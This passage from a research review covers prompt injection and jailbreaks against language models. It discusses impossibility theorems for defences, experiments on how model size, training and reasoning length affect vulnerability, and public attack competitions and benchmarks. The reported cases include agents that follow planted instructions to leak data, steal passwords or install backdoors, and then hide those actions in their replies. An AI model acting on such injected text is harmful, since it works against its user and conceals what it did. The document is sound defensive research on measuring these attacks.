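A simple case shows both the proof and its limits. Let each prompt be a number *x* from 0 to 1, let its score also be *x*, and set the threshold at 0.5. The wrapper must leave every number below 0.5 unchanged, including 0.4, 0.49 and 0.499. Because it is continuous, it can't jump at 0.5, so it must leave 0.5 unchanged too. That prompt scores 0.5, which isn't strictly below the threshold, so the wrapper is not complete.

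Yet the wrapper min(*x*, 0.5) lowers any score above 0.5 to 0.5, so no score exceeds the threshold. The table compares this wrapper with some alternatives.

| Wrapper | Continuous? | Leaves safe prompts unchanged? | Every score below 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower anything above 0.5 to 0.5 | Yes | Yes | No, but none is above 0.5 |
| Send 0.5 and everything above it to 0 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Send every prompt to 0 | Yes | No | Yes |
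| Lower anything above 0.49 to 0.49 | Yes | Except between 0.49 and 0.5 | Yes |

The basic theorem therefore guarantees only that a borderline prompt exists. Bhatt and colleagues accept that this is harmless if the model's behaviour at the threshold is harmless, and they recommend choosing the threshold so that it is. As the last row shows, a developer can also gain a small safety margin by slightly altering the prompts just below the threshold.

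### When unsafe prompts stay unsafe

A stronger theorem gives a condition under which some prompts remain above the threshold after rewriting. Given a measure of distance between prompts, it assumes the wrapper stretches the distance between any two prompts by at most a factor of *K*. It also uses ℓ, the fastest rate at which the score changes between a prompt and its rewritten version.

Let *z* be a borderline prompt that the wrapper leaves unchanged, and consider another prompt at distance *d* from it. The wrapper rewrites this second prompt to one within *Kd* of *z*, so it moves the prompt by at most (*K* + 1)*d* and lowers its score by at most ℓ(*K* + 1)*d*. If the original score exceeds the threshold by more than ℓ(*K* + 1)*d*, the rewritten prompt is still unsafe.

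In the number example, *K* and ℓ are both 1 for the wrapper min(*x*, 0.5). The prompt 0.7 is 0.2 away from the borderline prompt, so it would have to score more than 0.5 + 2 × 0.2, or 0.9, for the theorem to apply, but it scores only 0.7. In general, a prompt at distance *d* above the threshold scores 0.5 + *d* but would need more than 0.5 + 2*d*, so no prompt meets the condition. The same is true whenever ℓ equals the score's steepest slope anywhere. The theorem applies only if the score rises steeply in some direction while the wrapper moves prompts in directions that change the score slowly.

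Bhatt and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5 Turbo. They varied how indirect a harmful request was and how much it appealed to authority, had GPT-4.1 judge the responses, and placed the scores on a grid. Of the 82 filled cells, 66 were above the threshold for unsafe. One test used a wrapper that changed nothing, so all 66 stayed unsafe.

In a more informative test, the wrapper moved every cell almost at right angles to the direction that would reduce harm fastest. The three cells that the theorem predicted would stay unsafe did so, along with 65 others. When the researchers let the wrapper make discontinuous jumps of up to eight grid steps, no unsafe cells remained. The number of cells left unsafe depends heavily on whether the wrapper must be continuous and on which way it moves the prompts. These were simulated moves on a map of scores, so they don't show that anyone can write software that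 rewrites real prompts this well.

Real prompts are sequences of tokens, not points in a continuous space. Bhatt and colleagues extend measured scores to a continuous surface, but the borderline point on that surface may fall between real prompts, where no user could type it. For finite sets of prompts, they prove instead that a complete wrapper that leaves safe prompts unchanged must send two different prompts to the same result. For instance, if it replaces the supplier's email with a blank one, it must give the same result for an email that was already blank. This loses information about the attack but keeps the model safe, and Bhatt and colleagues themselves say that losing information is how the defence works.

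The paper lists defences its theorems don't cover, including safety training, changes to the model's architecture, blocklists, classifiers that reject prompts, filters on outputs and human review. The theorems apply to a wrapper meant to pass every harmless email unchanged and smoothly repair every malicious one, but not to a wrapper that refuses some emails.

### Instructions and data inside the model

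In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) argue that a model can't guarantee a property they call Semantic-Faithful Control if it converts all tokens into vectors in the same way, processes trusted and untrusted text together, and uses the result to make decisions such as whether to call a tool. The property requires those decisions to depend only on what the untrusted text means, not on its wording or encoding.

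The argument begins with whether the model can recover the source of a piece of text from its internal state. The states produced by trusted text have some probability distribution, and those produced by untrusted text have another. The total variation distance (TV) between the two is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. If both sources are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate for identifying the source from one state is:

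½(1 − TV)

With a TV of 0.98, for example, even the best classifier is wrong 1% of the time, and with a TV of 0.5, 25% of the time. These are error rates for identifying a source, not attack success rates, since a model that misidentifies the source of one word may still refuse to send the invoices.

Overlap is easy to prove for the initial vectors. The word "invoice" starts with the same vector whether Alice or the supplier wrote it. The model then combines each vector with information from the surrounding text, so later states could reliably record the source. Pant and colleagues assume without proof that these later states still overlap. They argue that a model with fully separated states couldn't process user input in the same space as instructions. But a model could, in principle, use one number in each vector to record the source and the rest for the content.

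Their measurements don't settle the question. In Llama 3.1 8B, they compared the average internal states for system prompts and user messages, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy. It rose from 0.61 at the first layer they measured to 0.91 at layer 8, then fell to 0.76 at the last. They take this as evidence of overlap, but the statistic can be small even for distributions that don't overlap, and total variation distance can't be calculated from it. The experiments by Ye and colleagues, in which a text's style influenced its apparent role more than its marker did, are more direct evidence that current models confuse sources.

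The argument has two more steps. First, untrusted text enters the computation behind the model's decisions, because the model can't summarize an email without processing it. Second, an attacker can express the same meaning in endless ways, but developers can train on only finitely many of them, so good behaviour on the training examples doesn't guarantee good behaviour on the rest.

At this point the proof concludes that the model behaves wrongly on an untrained wording, but it has established only that nothing guarantees the right behaviour. Testing a calculator on a thousand sums doesn't prove whether it will get any of the others wrong. Experiments, rather than the theorem, show that particular models fail, as when meaningless suffixes made earlier models answer forbidden questions. When Pant and colleagues tried five injection techniques on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, both models refused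 all five. The injected text changed the length and framing of some replies, which the researchers acknowledge doesn't violate their property.

The property also fits prompt injection imperfectly, because it allows a decision to depend on the meaning of untrusted text. The supplier's email means "send me the invoices", so an assistant that obeyed every such email, however it was worded, would satisfy the property and still be completely insecure.

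Pant and colleagues exempt architectures that enforce a separation:

- Separate encoders process trusted and untrusted text, which then interact only through a restricted interface.
- Fixed limits on attention prevent untrusted text from reaching the parts of the computation that make decisions.
- Permanent tags, which users can't forge, record the source of each token throughout the computation.
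- A policy engine outside the model decides which tool calls to allow.

An exemption means only that the theorem doesn't apply. A model could determine with certainty that the supplier wrote a request and still carry it out. A policy engine can block the tool call whatever the model concludes.

### The theorems and the three meanings of "unsecurable"

Most of these theorems concern the weakest sense of "unsecurable", that the model offers no perfect guarantee, usually by proving a limit on a particular defence. None of them gives an attack success rate.

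| Theorem | No perfect guarantee | Attacks succeed too often | No useful system can be secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amer and colleagues on guards and monitors | Proved for guards if the policy is undecidable and every string is a possible output | Not shown, because average error can be as low as anyone likes | Not shown, because exact monitors exist for decidable policies on actions |
| Glukhov and colleagues on encoded outputs | Proved for censors if the model can apply any code and the user may be able to undo it | Not shown | Not shown, and they recommend access controls |
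| Vassilev on guardrails | Not shown, because the proof concerns compressibility, not harm | Not shown | Not shown |
| Ball and colleagues on fast prompt filters | Proved for specially constructed models, if time-lock puzzles are secure | Not shown | Not shown, because the theorem doesn't cover checks on actions |
| Bhatt and colleagues on wrappers | Proved for continuous wrappers that leave safe prompts unchanged, but only for a borderline input unless the steepness condition holds | Not shown | Not shown, because blocklists, output filters and human review are exempt |
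| Pant and colleagues on instructions and data | Finite training alone gives no guarantee, but the proof doesn't show that every such model fails | Not shown | Not shown, because outside policy engines are exempt |

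## Controlled experiments on model scale and vulnerability

The impossibility theorems do not show whether more capable models are easier or harder to attack. A more capable model can read more kinds of text and do more of what the text asks, which helps an attacker. But it may also be better at recognizing that a supplier has no authority over Alice's mailbox. The cleanest tests compare models from the same family, which have similar designs and training, and vary one thing: the model's size, its training, or how long it reasons before answering.

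### Three things that may grow with capability

Whether a planted instruction works depends on three properties of the model, and each may grow with capability:

- the range of inputs it understands, since a message in base64 can't hijack a model that can't decode it
- its readiness to obey orders in those inputs, which developers increase when they train it to follow instructions
- its ability to tell whose orders they are, and so to ignore the supplier's

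Growth in the first two helps the attacker, while growth in the third helps the defender. An attack success rate combines all three. Suppose a small model understands 40% of planted instructions and carries out 90% of those, while a larger one understands all of them and carries out 45%. The attack success rates are 36% and 45%, so the larger model is easier to attack, even though it resists 55% of the instructions it understands and the small one resists only 10%. Researchers could partly separate these effects by first giving each model the attacker's task as an ordinary request, then counting only attacks whose tasks it can do. Most of the studies below report the combined rate.

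### Early evidence of inverse scaling

Inverse scaling means that performance or safety gets worse as models become larger or more capable. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports on the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks that show this effect. Of the 99 submissions, 11 won prizes, including a prompt injection task.

In that task, the researchers prompted the model to repeat or capitalize a series of sentences without following any instructions in them. They gave it several worked examples, then a sentence containing a command, such as one to list the Seven Dwarves, which the model was supposed to treat like the other sentences. They measured the model's loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct continuation. A perfect model has a loss of 0.

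Loss was high for the smallest models, fell as training computation increased to about 10²¹ arithmetic operations, then rose again in every series of models, so performance followed an inverted U. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the smallest models couldn't do the task at all, mid-sized ones could copy the pattern in the examples, and the largest began to follow the planted commands. The highest losses among large models came from two series that OpenAI and Anthropic had tuned on human judgements of good answers, which fits this explanation.

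As the researchers point out, loss is an imperfect measure because it can rise when a model merely becomes more confident in a wrong answer. If the probability of the correct continuation falls from 10% to 1%, the loss doubles from 2.3 to 4.6, but the model would usually be wrong in both cases. The prompts were also unbroken text, with no role markers to separate instructions from data. The task therefore tested whether a model gives an earlier instruction priority over a later one, which is only part of what Alice's assistant has to do.

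Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024), in *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, tried a similar attack on six model families. They asked the models to translate questions from a set of 817, then added a prefix to each question telling the model to answer it instead. The usual translation score, which measures word overlap with a reference translation, was misleading. In one example, a good translation scored 23 and a sentence that answered the question scored 39. They therefore counted the outputs that ended with a question mark. This measure is also crude, because a blank output counts as a successful attack.

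Larger models generally translated better without the attack. Under attack, OpenAI's GPT-3 and InstructGPT models did best at the second or third of four sizes when translating from English into German or French, and the largest did much worse. But two later OpenAI models of the same size as the largest reversed the decline. Meta's Llama 2 models also got worse with size when they had no worked example, though some of that decline occurred without the attack. Giving them one worked example mostly removed the decline. The chat version of Llama 2, which Meta had trained to follow instructions, got worse and then better as size increased.

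Instruction tuning thus accompanied both the worst results in the contest and some of the recoveries in translation. InstructGPT, named for this tuning, still performed worse at larger sizes. Instruction tuning can make a model obey more instructions or teach it which ones matter, and which effect is stronger presumably depends on the training examples. Sun and Miceli-Barone also suggest that training on computer code helped the later OpenAI models.

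They propose a second form of inverse scaling, in which models resist attacks less well in the language they know best. Under attack, the models translated 63% of questions from German into English but only 49% from English into German. Without the attack, the gap was slightly larger, at 90% to 73%. Models seem more likely to answer English questions instead of translating them, even when nobody tells them to, so the comparison isn't good evidence about injection in particular.

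### Larger Llama and Qwen models

*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) mainly describes a way to train models against prompt injection, but it also compares three Llama models without that training. They are, from least to most able to follow instructions, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B. The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Llama 3.3 70B, the most capable of the three, had the highest attack success rate on every benchmark in the comparison.

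Two of the three models are the same size, so any differences between them must come from training. Chen and colleagues would have preferred to train models of several sizes with the same recipe, but lacked the resources. They call the comparison a proxy study because they assume that Meta trained all three models similarly.

They also ran an adaptive attack on the 8B model and Llama 3.3 70B. A program used each model's internal calculations to search for a string that would make it follow a planted instruction to print a particular word. On 208 examples, this succeeded 87.0% of the time against the smaller model and 98.1% against the larger one. After the defensive training, the rates were 20.7% and 47.1%, so the attack succeeded more than twice as often against the larger model. They used different training settings for the two models, which may account for part of that gap.

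In tests that require tool calls, a model can appear secure because it isn't capable enough to carry out an attacker's instructions. AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, gives a model 97 such tasks and counts an injection as successful if the model makes the call the attacker wants. Chen and colleagues tested two Alibaba models. Qwen3-4B completed 43.3% of its users' tasks and followed 3.4% of injections, while Qwen3.6-27B completed 89.7% and followed 26.7%. The models belong to different generations, so this isn't a clean test of size. But a model that fails at more than half of what its user asks will probably also fail at much of what an attacker asks. Capability and vulnerability don't always rise together, since Llama 3.3 70B completed more tasks and followed fewer injections after defensive training.

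*Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compares five model sizes from one generation, Qwen 2.5, and adds a Llama model. The 480 test prompts combine 40 planted instructions with six framings and two kinds of harmless material.

| Model | Accuracy on harmless tasks | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 75% | 32.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 91.7% | 37.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 100% | 37.1% |
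| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 47.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 100% | 42.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 27.1% |

Within the Qwen family, the rate rises by 15 percentage points from the smallest model to the 7B, then falls by 4.5 points at 14B. The fall is weak evidence that the trend reverses, because the researchers stored the 14B model's parameters at lower precision to fit it on one graphics card, which may have changed its behaviour. A fall of that size could also be due to chance, even if the 480 prompts were independent. The overall rise is harder to dismiss, although the smallest model's errors on harmless tasks suggest that it also misunderstood some attacks.

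Llama 3.1 8B was less vulnerable than every Qwen model, including the smallest, and 20 points less vulnerable than the Qwen model closest to it in size. Yu and colleagues conclude that size alone doesn't explain vulnerability and suggest differences in training and chat templates as possible causes.

These newer comparisons of model size and vulnerability to injection cover only Llama and Qwen models with at most 70 billion parameters. They give some support to the idea that more capable models are easier to hijack if they haven't been trained to resist. They don't establish how size affects vulnerability in the largest commercial models, whose developers train them against injection and publish little about how.

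### Recognizing an order and resisting it

Yu and colleagues also looked for signs that a model can distinguish instructions from data. They put the same command, such as a request to add two numbers, after a phrase telling the model either to carry it out or to summarize it. They then trained a simple classifier to identify the command's role from the model's internal state. The classifier could have relied on quotation marks to identify the role, so the researchers reversed the relationship between quotation marks and roles when they tested it.

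The classifier scored 0.924 on Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.918 on Llama 3.1 8B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier that used only surface features such as length and punctuation scored 0.508. In an easier version of the test, the researchers could read the role perfectly from some layer of every model in the table above, even the smallest. The differences in attack success therefore don't seem to come from some of these models lacking any internal record of the distinction.

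This does not necessarily conflict with the experiments in which Ye and colleagues found that a passage's style influenced its apparent role more than its marker did. Yu and colleagues stated the role in plain words in the user's message, and a model may interpret "summarize this note" correctly but still give too little weight to a tool marker.

An internal record of a command's role also doesn't guarantee the right action. In Qwen 2.5 7B, which has 28 layers, Yu and colleagues took pairs of prompts that called for different tools and swapped the part of the model's internal state along the direction separating orders from data. The swap never changed the model's choice of tool at layers 8 to 16, but it changed 82% to 98% of choices at layers 18 to 22. The researchers could read the role at earlier layers than those where changing it affected the action.

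In their AgentDojo tests, editing the internal state along the same direction reduced the success rate of injections in simulated Slack conversations only from 34.6% to 33.8%. Editing along a different direction, which the researchers derived by comparing successful and failed attacks in Slack, reduced it to 21.2%. A distinction that is easy to detect in simple prompts may therefore have little to do with whether a real attack succeeds.

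Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, found a similar gap between recognizing irrelevant reasoning and resisting it, and the gap widened with model size. They studied reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Larger models in DeepSeek's R1-Distill family were better at judging whether a passage of reasoning addressed the question. The researchers then inserted the beginning of an irrelevant passage into each model's own reasoning and let it continue. In this test, the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, scored 1.3 times as high as the largest, with 70 billion.

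Larger models in two other families, s1.1 and EXAONE Deep, also recovered less well from short irrelevant passages. An instruction to look for mistakes had almost no effect. The 70B model continued the inserted line of thought in 28 of the 30 failures that the researchers examined.

Yang and colleagues also tested a jailbreak on 200 harmful questions, and found that the effect of model size depended on where the attacker's text appeared. The smallest model in each family was the most robust when they put the question and a short argument for answering it into the model's reasoning. When they put nearly identical text in the user's message, larger R1-Distill models were more robust. Someone who emails Alice can't write directly into her assistant's reasoning, but Yang and colleagues warn that a web page retrieved partway through the reasoning could have a similar effect. They didn't test this.

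### Jailbreaks: understanding more and refusing less

Jailbreak experiments don't measure whether a model can tell its user from a stranger, because the attacker is the user. They still provide evidence about what a model understands and is ready to do.

Goldstein, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Large Language Models in Infinitely Many Ways*, tested how well three sizes of Llama 3.1 handle encoded requests. They wrote 50 safe and 50 harmful prompts and gave each model both the plain and the encoded versions. When they asked in code for the capital of France, the 8B model repeated one word over and over, while the 70B and 405B models replied correctly in the same code. The larger models understood more of the encoded prompts and gave more unsafe answers to the harmful ones.

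The 8B model was safer largely because it couldn't follow the conversation. Goldstein and colleagues showed this by counting refusals separately from unreadable and irrelevant answers. The larger models could read a code that their safety training evidently hadn't covered, a clear example of how handling a wider range of inputs can help an attacker. The result comes from one model family and a small set of prompts, so the mechanism is more convincing than any particular rate.

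Larger models don't do worse against every jailbreak. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) tested three Qwen 2.5 models on 200 harmful requests, allowing ten attempts at each. It compared three attacks: ready-made templates, prompts that another model rewrote after each failure, and a gradient search, which uses the target's internal calculations to find an effective string.

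| Attack | 0.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made templates | 99% | 98% | 94% |
| Rewriting by another model | 99% | 97% | 97% |
| Gradient search | 99% | 81% | 73% |

Size gave substantial protection only against the gradient search, which also requires the most computation of the three attacks. Between the smallest and largest models, the computation needed to succeed on half of the requests grew from 20 trillion to 400 trillion operations for the gradient search, but only from about 8 trillion to 23 trillion for the templates.

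The twentyfold increase in computation overstates the gain in robustness. In the researchers' formula, the computation needed to run a model is proportional to its number of parameters, and the 7B model has about 14 times as many as the 0.5B. Most of the increase therefore comes from running a larger target, not from needing more attempts. An attacker can also avoid some of this computation by searching for strings on one model and trying them on another. When the researchers did this against Qwen3-8B, 15% of the attacks succeeded.

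Ehghaghi and colleagues then held size constant and varied training. They attacked Tulu 3, an 8B model whose developers published a version from every training stage. The developers started with a base model that only predicted text, then trained it on example answers, then on comparisons between better and worse answers, and finally with rewards for solving problems that software could check.

| Stage of training | Templates | Rewriting | Gradient search |
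|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Example answers | 50% | 42% | 31% |
| Comparisons of answers | 67% | 75% | 52% |
| Checkable problems | 90% | 79% | 54% |

The first training stage made the model much more robust, and the later stages partly undid that. The attack success rate with templates rose from 50% to 90% with no change in model size, while a fourteenfold difference in size among the Qwen models lowered it by only five points. The experiment didn't identify the cause of this reversal. The later stages may have rewarded the model for completing tasks and given it less practice at refusing them.

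Reinforcement learning for safety also had uneven effects on Qwen3-4B. It lowered the success rate of jailbreaks by rewriting from 98% to 75%, but raised the success rate of jailbreaks by gradient search from 36% to 67%. Testing only one of these attacks would have given a misleading picture of the training.

### Training against attacks at different sizes

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested the widest range of model sizes in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, using the Pythia family from about 8 million to 12 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 from 0.5 to 14 billion. Most of their tasks asked a model to classify text, for example as spam or not spam, while an attacker added a string designed to change the answer. They counted only items the model had classified correctly before the attack, so a model couldn't appear robust merely because it was already wrong.

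These attacks test how easily added text disrupts a model's decision, without giving the model an instruction to obey. They are closer to the meaningless suffixes used in some jailbreaks than to the supplier's email.

Larger models that had not been trained against attacks were sometimes more robust than smaller ones and sometimes not. On film reviews, a gradient search succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no apparent difference when the task was to judge whether one word was longer than another.

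The trend was clearer in one jailbreak test, where larger Qwen 2.5 chat models were consistently harder to push into answering harmful questions they had previously refused. Unlike most of the other models, the Qwen models had received safety training. Howe and colleagues suspect that larger models learn more from such training.

The experiments used adversarial training, which repeatedly attacks a model and trains it on the results. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computation to reach a given level of robustness. They were also often better at resisting kinds of attack that the training hadn't included.

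Howe and colleagues then asked how much more an attacker must spend when a defender spends more. If *D* is the computation used for adversarial training and *A* is what an attacker needs to reach a fixed success rate, the relationship is roughly:

*A* ∝ *D*ˢ

If *s* is 1, an attacker must double their compute whenever the defender does. If *s* is 0.5, the attacker only has to double their compute when the defender quadruples theirs. For spam classification with an attack success rate of 2%, *s* was below 1 at every model size tested, so attackers gained if both sides increased compute by the same factor.

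However, larger models shifted the whole curve in the defender's favour, and Howe and colleagues think that attacking sufficiently large models might eventually take more compute than defending them. They are projecting from models with at most 12 billion parameters doing a narrow task. The shift still counts against the idea that scale must favour attackers, because it shows a way for defenders to use a larger model's ability to learn.

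### More time to reason

Developers can also make a model more capable by letting it reason for longer. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, varied the length of reasoning in 12 open models without changing the models. They set limits ranging from 100 to 16,000 tokens. If a model reached its limit, they cut off its reasoning and prompted it for an answer. If it stopped early, they added the word "Wait" so that it would continue.

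Models generally resisted prompt injection better when they were allowed to reason for longer. Each test prompt contained a main instruction, some data, and an unrelated instruction hidden in the data. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of the hidden instructions at the shortest reasoning limit and about 75% at the longest. It also resisted more attempts to extract a secret from its prompt, rising from about 60% to 80%. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed, and Qwen3-8B refused about 70% at every limit.

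Wu and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the prompts explicitly telling the models to ignore instructions in the data. Extra reasoning gave the models more opportunity to apply that rule. It may help less with harmful requests because whether a request is harmful is often ambiguous. By the same logic, extra reasoning might help Alice's assistant more if she asks only for a summary than if she asks it to deal with whatever has come in.

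Results for OpenAI's GPT-5 are less consistent. When Chen and colleagues tested it on the collection of hidden instructions that Wu and colleagues used, attacks succeeded 52.8% of the time with no reasoning, 64.5% with a little and 52.6% with a lot. In web browsing, attackers diverted the model at some point in 44.1% of cases without reasoning and never with it, but they never completed their whole task at any setting. Chen and colleagues accessed GPT-5 through OpenAI's service, which may include hidden defences, so these figures describe the complete product.

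Longer reasoning can do harm if anyone can read it. Wu and colleagues checked whether unsafe material appeared anywhere in the reasoning, even if the final answer was safe. If each token has at least a probability *p* of being unsafe, the chance that at least one of *L* tokens is unsafe is at least:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴸ

If an event has a one in 10,000 chance of occurring at each token, the chance that it occurs at least once is about 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. In the injection test, the share of cases in which R1-Qwen-14B's reasoning showed no influence from the hidden instruction fell from about 90% to below 20% as the token limit increased. Such influence matters if the reasoning contains a password or instructions for a weapon. Wu and colleagues accept that it matters less for injection, because the attacker usually needs to change the final output.

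The risk is greater if the model can use tools while it reasons, since the software may carry out a call before the model has finished considering whether to make it. In an experiment with planted instructions, Phi-4-reasoning, a Microsoft model, avoided every unsafe call when limited to 100 tokens of reasoning, but only about 87% of them with 8,000. The models tested had no built-in ability to call tools, so Wu and colleagues simulated it by describing a format for the calls in the prompt. Models trained to use tools while reasoning might do better or worse.

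## Attack competitions, cross-model tests and incidents

Evidence about the commercial models that people connect to their email comes from public competitions, benchmarks and developers' own tests, which measure how often attacks succeed against finished products. Because products differ in training, safeguards and much else, a difference in their attack success rates is weak evidence about capability.

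### A competition in concealed attacks

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week public competition hosted by the security company Gray Swan AI and sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. The 464 participants tried to hijack 13 models by planting text in material the models would read. They made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded.

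The competition had 41 scenarios. In 18 the model used tools for tasks such as shopping or finance, in 15 it worked on software, and in 8 it operated a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. In one scenario, which closely resembles Alice's situation, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email, and the attacker controls the text of one marketing message. The attacker has to make the assistant leave another message, about an important contract deadline, out of the summary and mark it as read.

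An attack generally counted as successful only if the model took the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. This requirement lowers the success rates because it excludes harmful actions that the model disclosed, such as sending Alice's invoices to a stranger and then telling her about it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest success rate, at 8.5%. It took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply gave no sign of the action in about 53% of those cases. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 0.5%, while Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, from the same family, had rates of 1.0% and 1.3%. The most robust models took the harmful action in 1% to 3% of attempts, so their success rates leave out many hijackings.

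| Setting | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Tool use | 4.82% |
| Computer use | 3.13% |
| Coding | 2.51% |

The rules favoured the attackers in some ways. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which tool call they needed. Dziemian and colleagues also asked companies to turn off any filters around their models. But each attack was limited to one piece of text and one turn. The researchers regard the rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind, not as an estimate of how often real ones succeed.

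They then replayed 2,679 successful attacks against every model. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba, worked on Opus 4.5. An attack that works on the most robust model can therefore often be used on other models.

One family of attacks told the model that it was inside a simulation with a control panel. With small changes of wording, these attacks succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Dziemian and colleagues suspect a weakness in something the models share, such as training to follow instructions. That would fit the view that prompt injection exploits a trained ability rather than a bug, but other things the developers have in common could also explain the pattern.

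### Capability scores predict little

Dziemian and colleagues compared the success rates with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. More capable models tended to be slightly harder to attack, with a correlation of −0.31. Chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about 30% of the time. With only 13 models, the data are compatible with correlations from about −0.7 to about 0.3, so they don't show that capability is irrelevant.

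The competition does show that models with similar capability can differ a lot in how often attacks succeed. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA Diamond, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its capability. The ordering within the Claude family is not a clean comparison, because the organizers turned off reasoning for most models, including the two larger Claude models, but left it on for Haiku 4.5.

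An earlier Gray Swan competition, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025), led to a similar conclusion. In March and April 2025, nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attack attempts against 22 models. Every model failed at least once in each of the 44 scenarios. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had comparable capability but differed substantially in robustness. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o, with no matching gain in security.

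Participants in that competition could attack either directly, as the user, or indirectly, through material the model read. Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct ones in 5.7%. For forbidden actions, such as an unauthorized purchase, the gap was wider, at 36.8% against 4.2%. Models may have had more training against attacks by users than against attacks in documents. However, participants chose their method, so the goals of direct and indirect attacks may have differed in difficulty.

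Counted per attempt, about 3.4% of attacks succeeded in the 2025 competition and 3.2% in the later one. These rates are a poor measure of progress over the year because the later competition accepted only indirect attacks, usually required concealment, and used different models and scenarios. The older attacks have become much less effective against Anthropic's models. Anthropic stopped reporting results on the benchmark that Zou and colleagues built from their competition because several successive Claude models had scored at or near the maximum.

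Attackers' effort also varied between models. OpenAI's o3 entered the 2025 competition late, when participants had already learned what worked, and Zou and colleagues warn that this may have raised its measured attack success rate. In the later competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro had by far the highest attack success rate when people could choose their targets. When the researchers replayed the same attacks against every model, the attacks succeeded against Gemini 45% of the time, less often than against Qwen3 VL (53%) and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier (51%).

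### The same attacks in a controlled environment

A benchmark can remove differences in attackers' effort by using fixed attacks. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models this way. Each model worked on up to 40 tasks, such as fixing a program or organizing files, by issuing one command at a time in an isolated environment. The researchers planted instructions in places the model would come across, including file names, configuration files and the output of commands. The 56 attacks included stealing passwords and installing backdoors.

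Across 26,220 runs without defences, the average attack success rate was 19.6% when an LLM judged whether the attack had influenced the model's actions, and 15.4% when a program looked for concrete traces such as a stolen file. Newer models weren't consistently safer.

| Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success, LLM judge | Attack success, program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17.5% | 16.8% | 7.5% |
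| GPT-4o-mini | 77.5% | 33.8% | 27.1% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 65.0% | 8.4% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5 | 92.5% | 26.3% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.5% | 12.6% | 19.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.0% | 8.4% | 8.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.5% | 3.2% | 11.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.0% | 23.2% | 18.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview | 92.5% | 41.9% | 36.2% |

GPT-5 completed the user's task in 94.3% of the runs with an attack, more than any other model. It often treated planted instructions as steps the task required and carried them out along with the legitimate work. A user who checked only whether the job was done would rarely notice a problem. GPT-3.5 Turbo had a lower attack success rate, but it also failed at most of its users' tasks, so the lower rate is poor evidence that it resisted the attacks.

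Sonnet 4.6 has the lowest rate in the LLM judge's column, but Nguyen and colleagues warn against taking this as evidence of robustness. A spending limit cut its runs short, so some may have ended before the model could finish the attacker's task. The program found traces of successful attacks in 11.4% of Sonnet's runs, more than for Haiku 4.5. The judge also agreed only moderately with people who labelled a sample of runs, and it tended to miss successful attacks.

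Attack success correlated only weakly with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning (−0.28, close to the figure from the competition). Models that took more steps to finish ordinary tasks were attacked successfully more often (correlation about 0.50). But within a single model, longer runs were no more likely to fail, so extra steps don't seem to be the cause.

The software around the model, known as the harness, also affects the result. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 combinations of model, task and attack that had succeeded and repeated them in two commercial coding assistants, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI. Only 102 (22.4%) succeeded again. The harness doesn't account for the whole drop, because the researchers had selected attacks that worked once, and some would probably have failed on a second try in the original software. Dziemian and colleagues found that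 many of their own successful attacks failed when repeated against the same model.

### Stronger attackers

Success also depends on the attacker's ability. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, measured this for jailbreaks by having language models attack one another. They trained 22 open models not to refuse, so that the models would carry out attacks. They then tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs on 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts at each.

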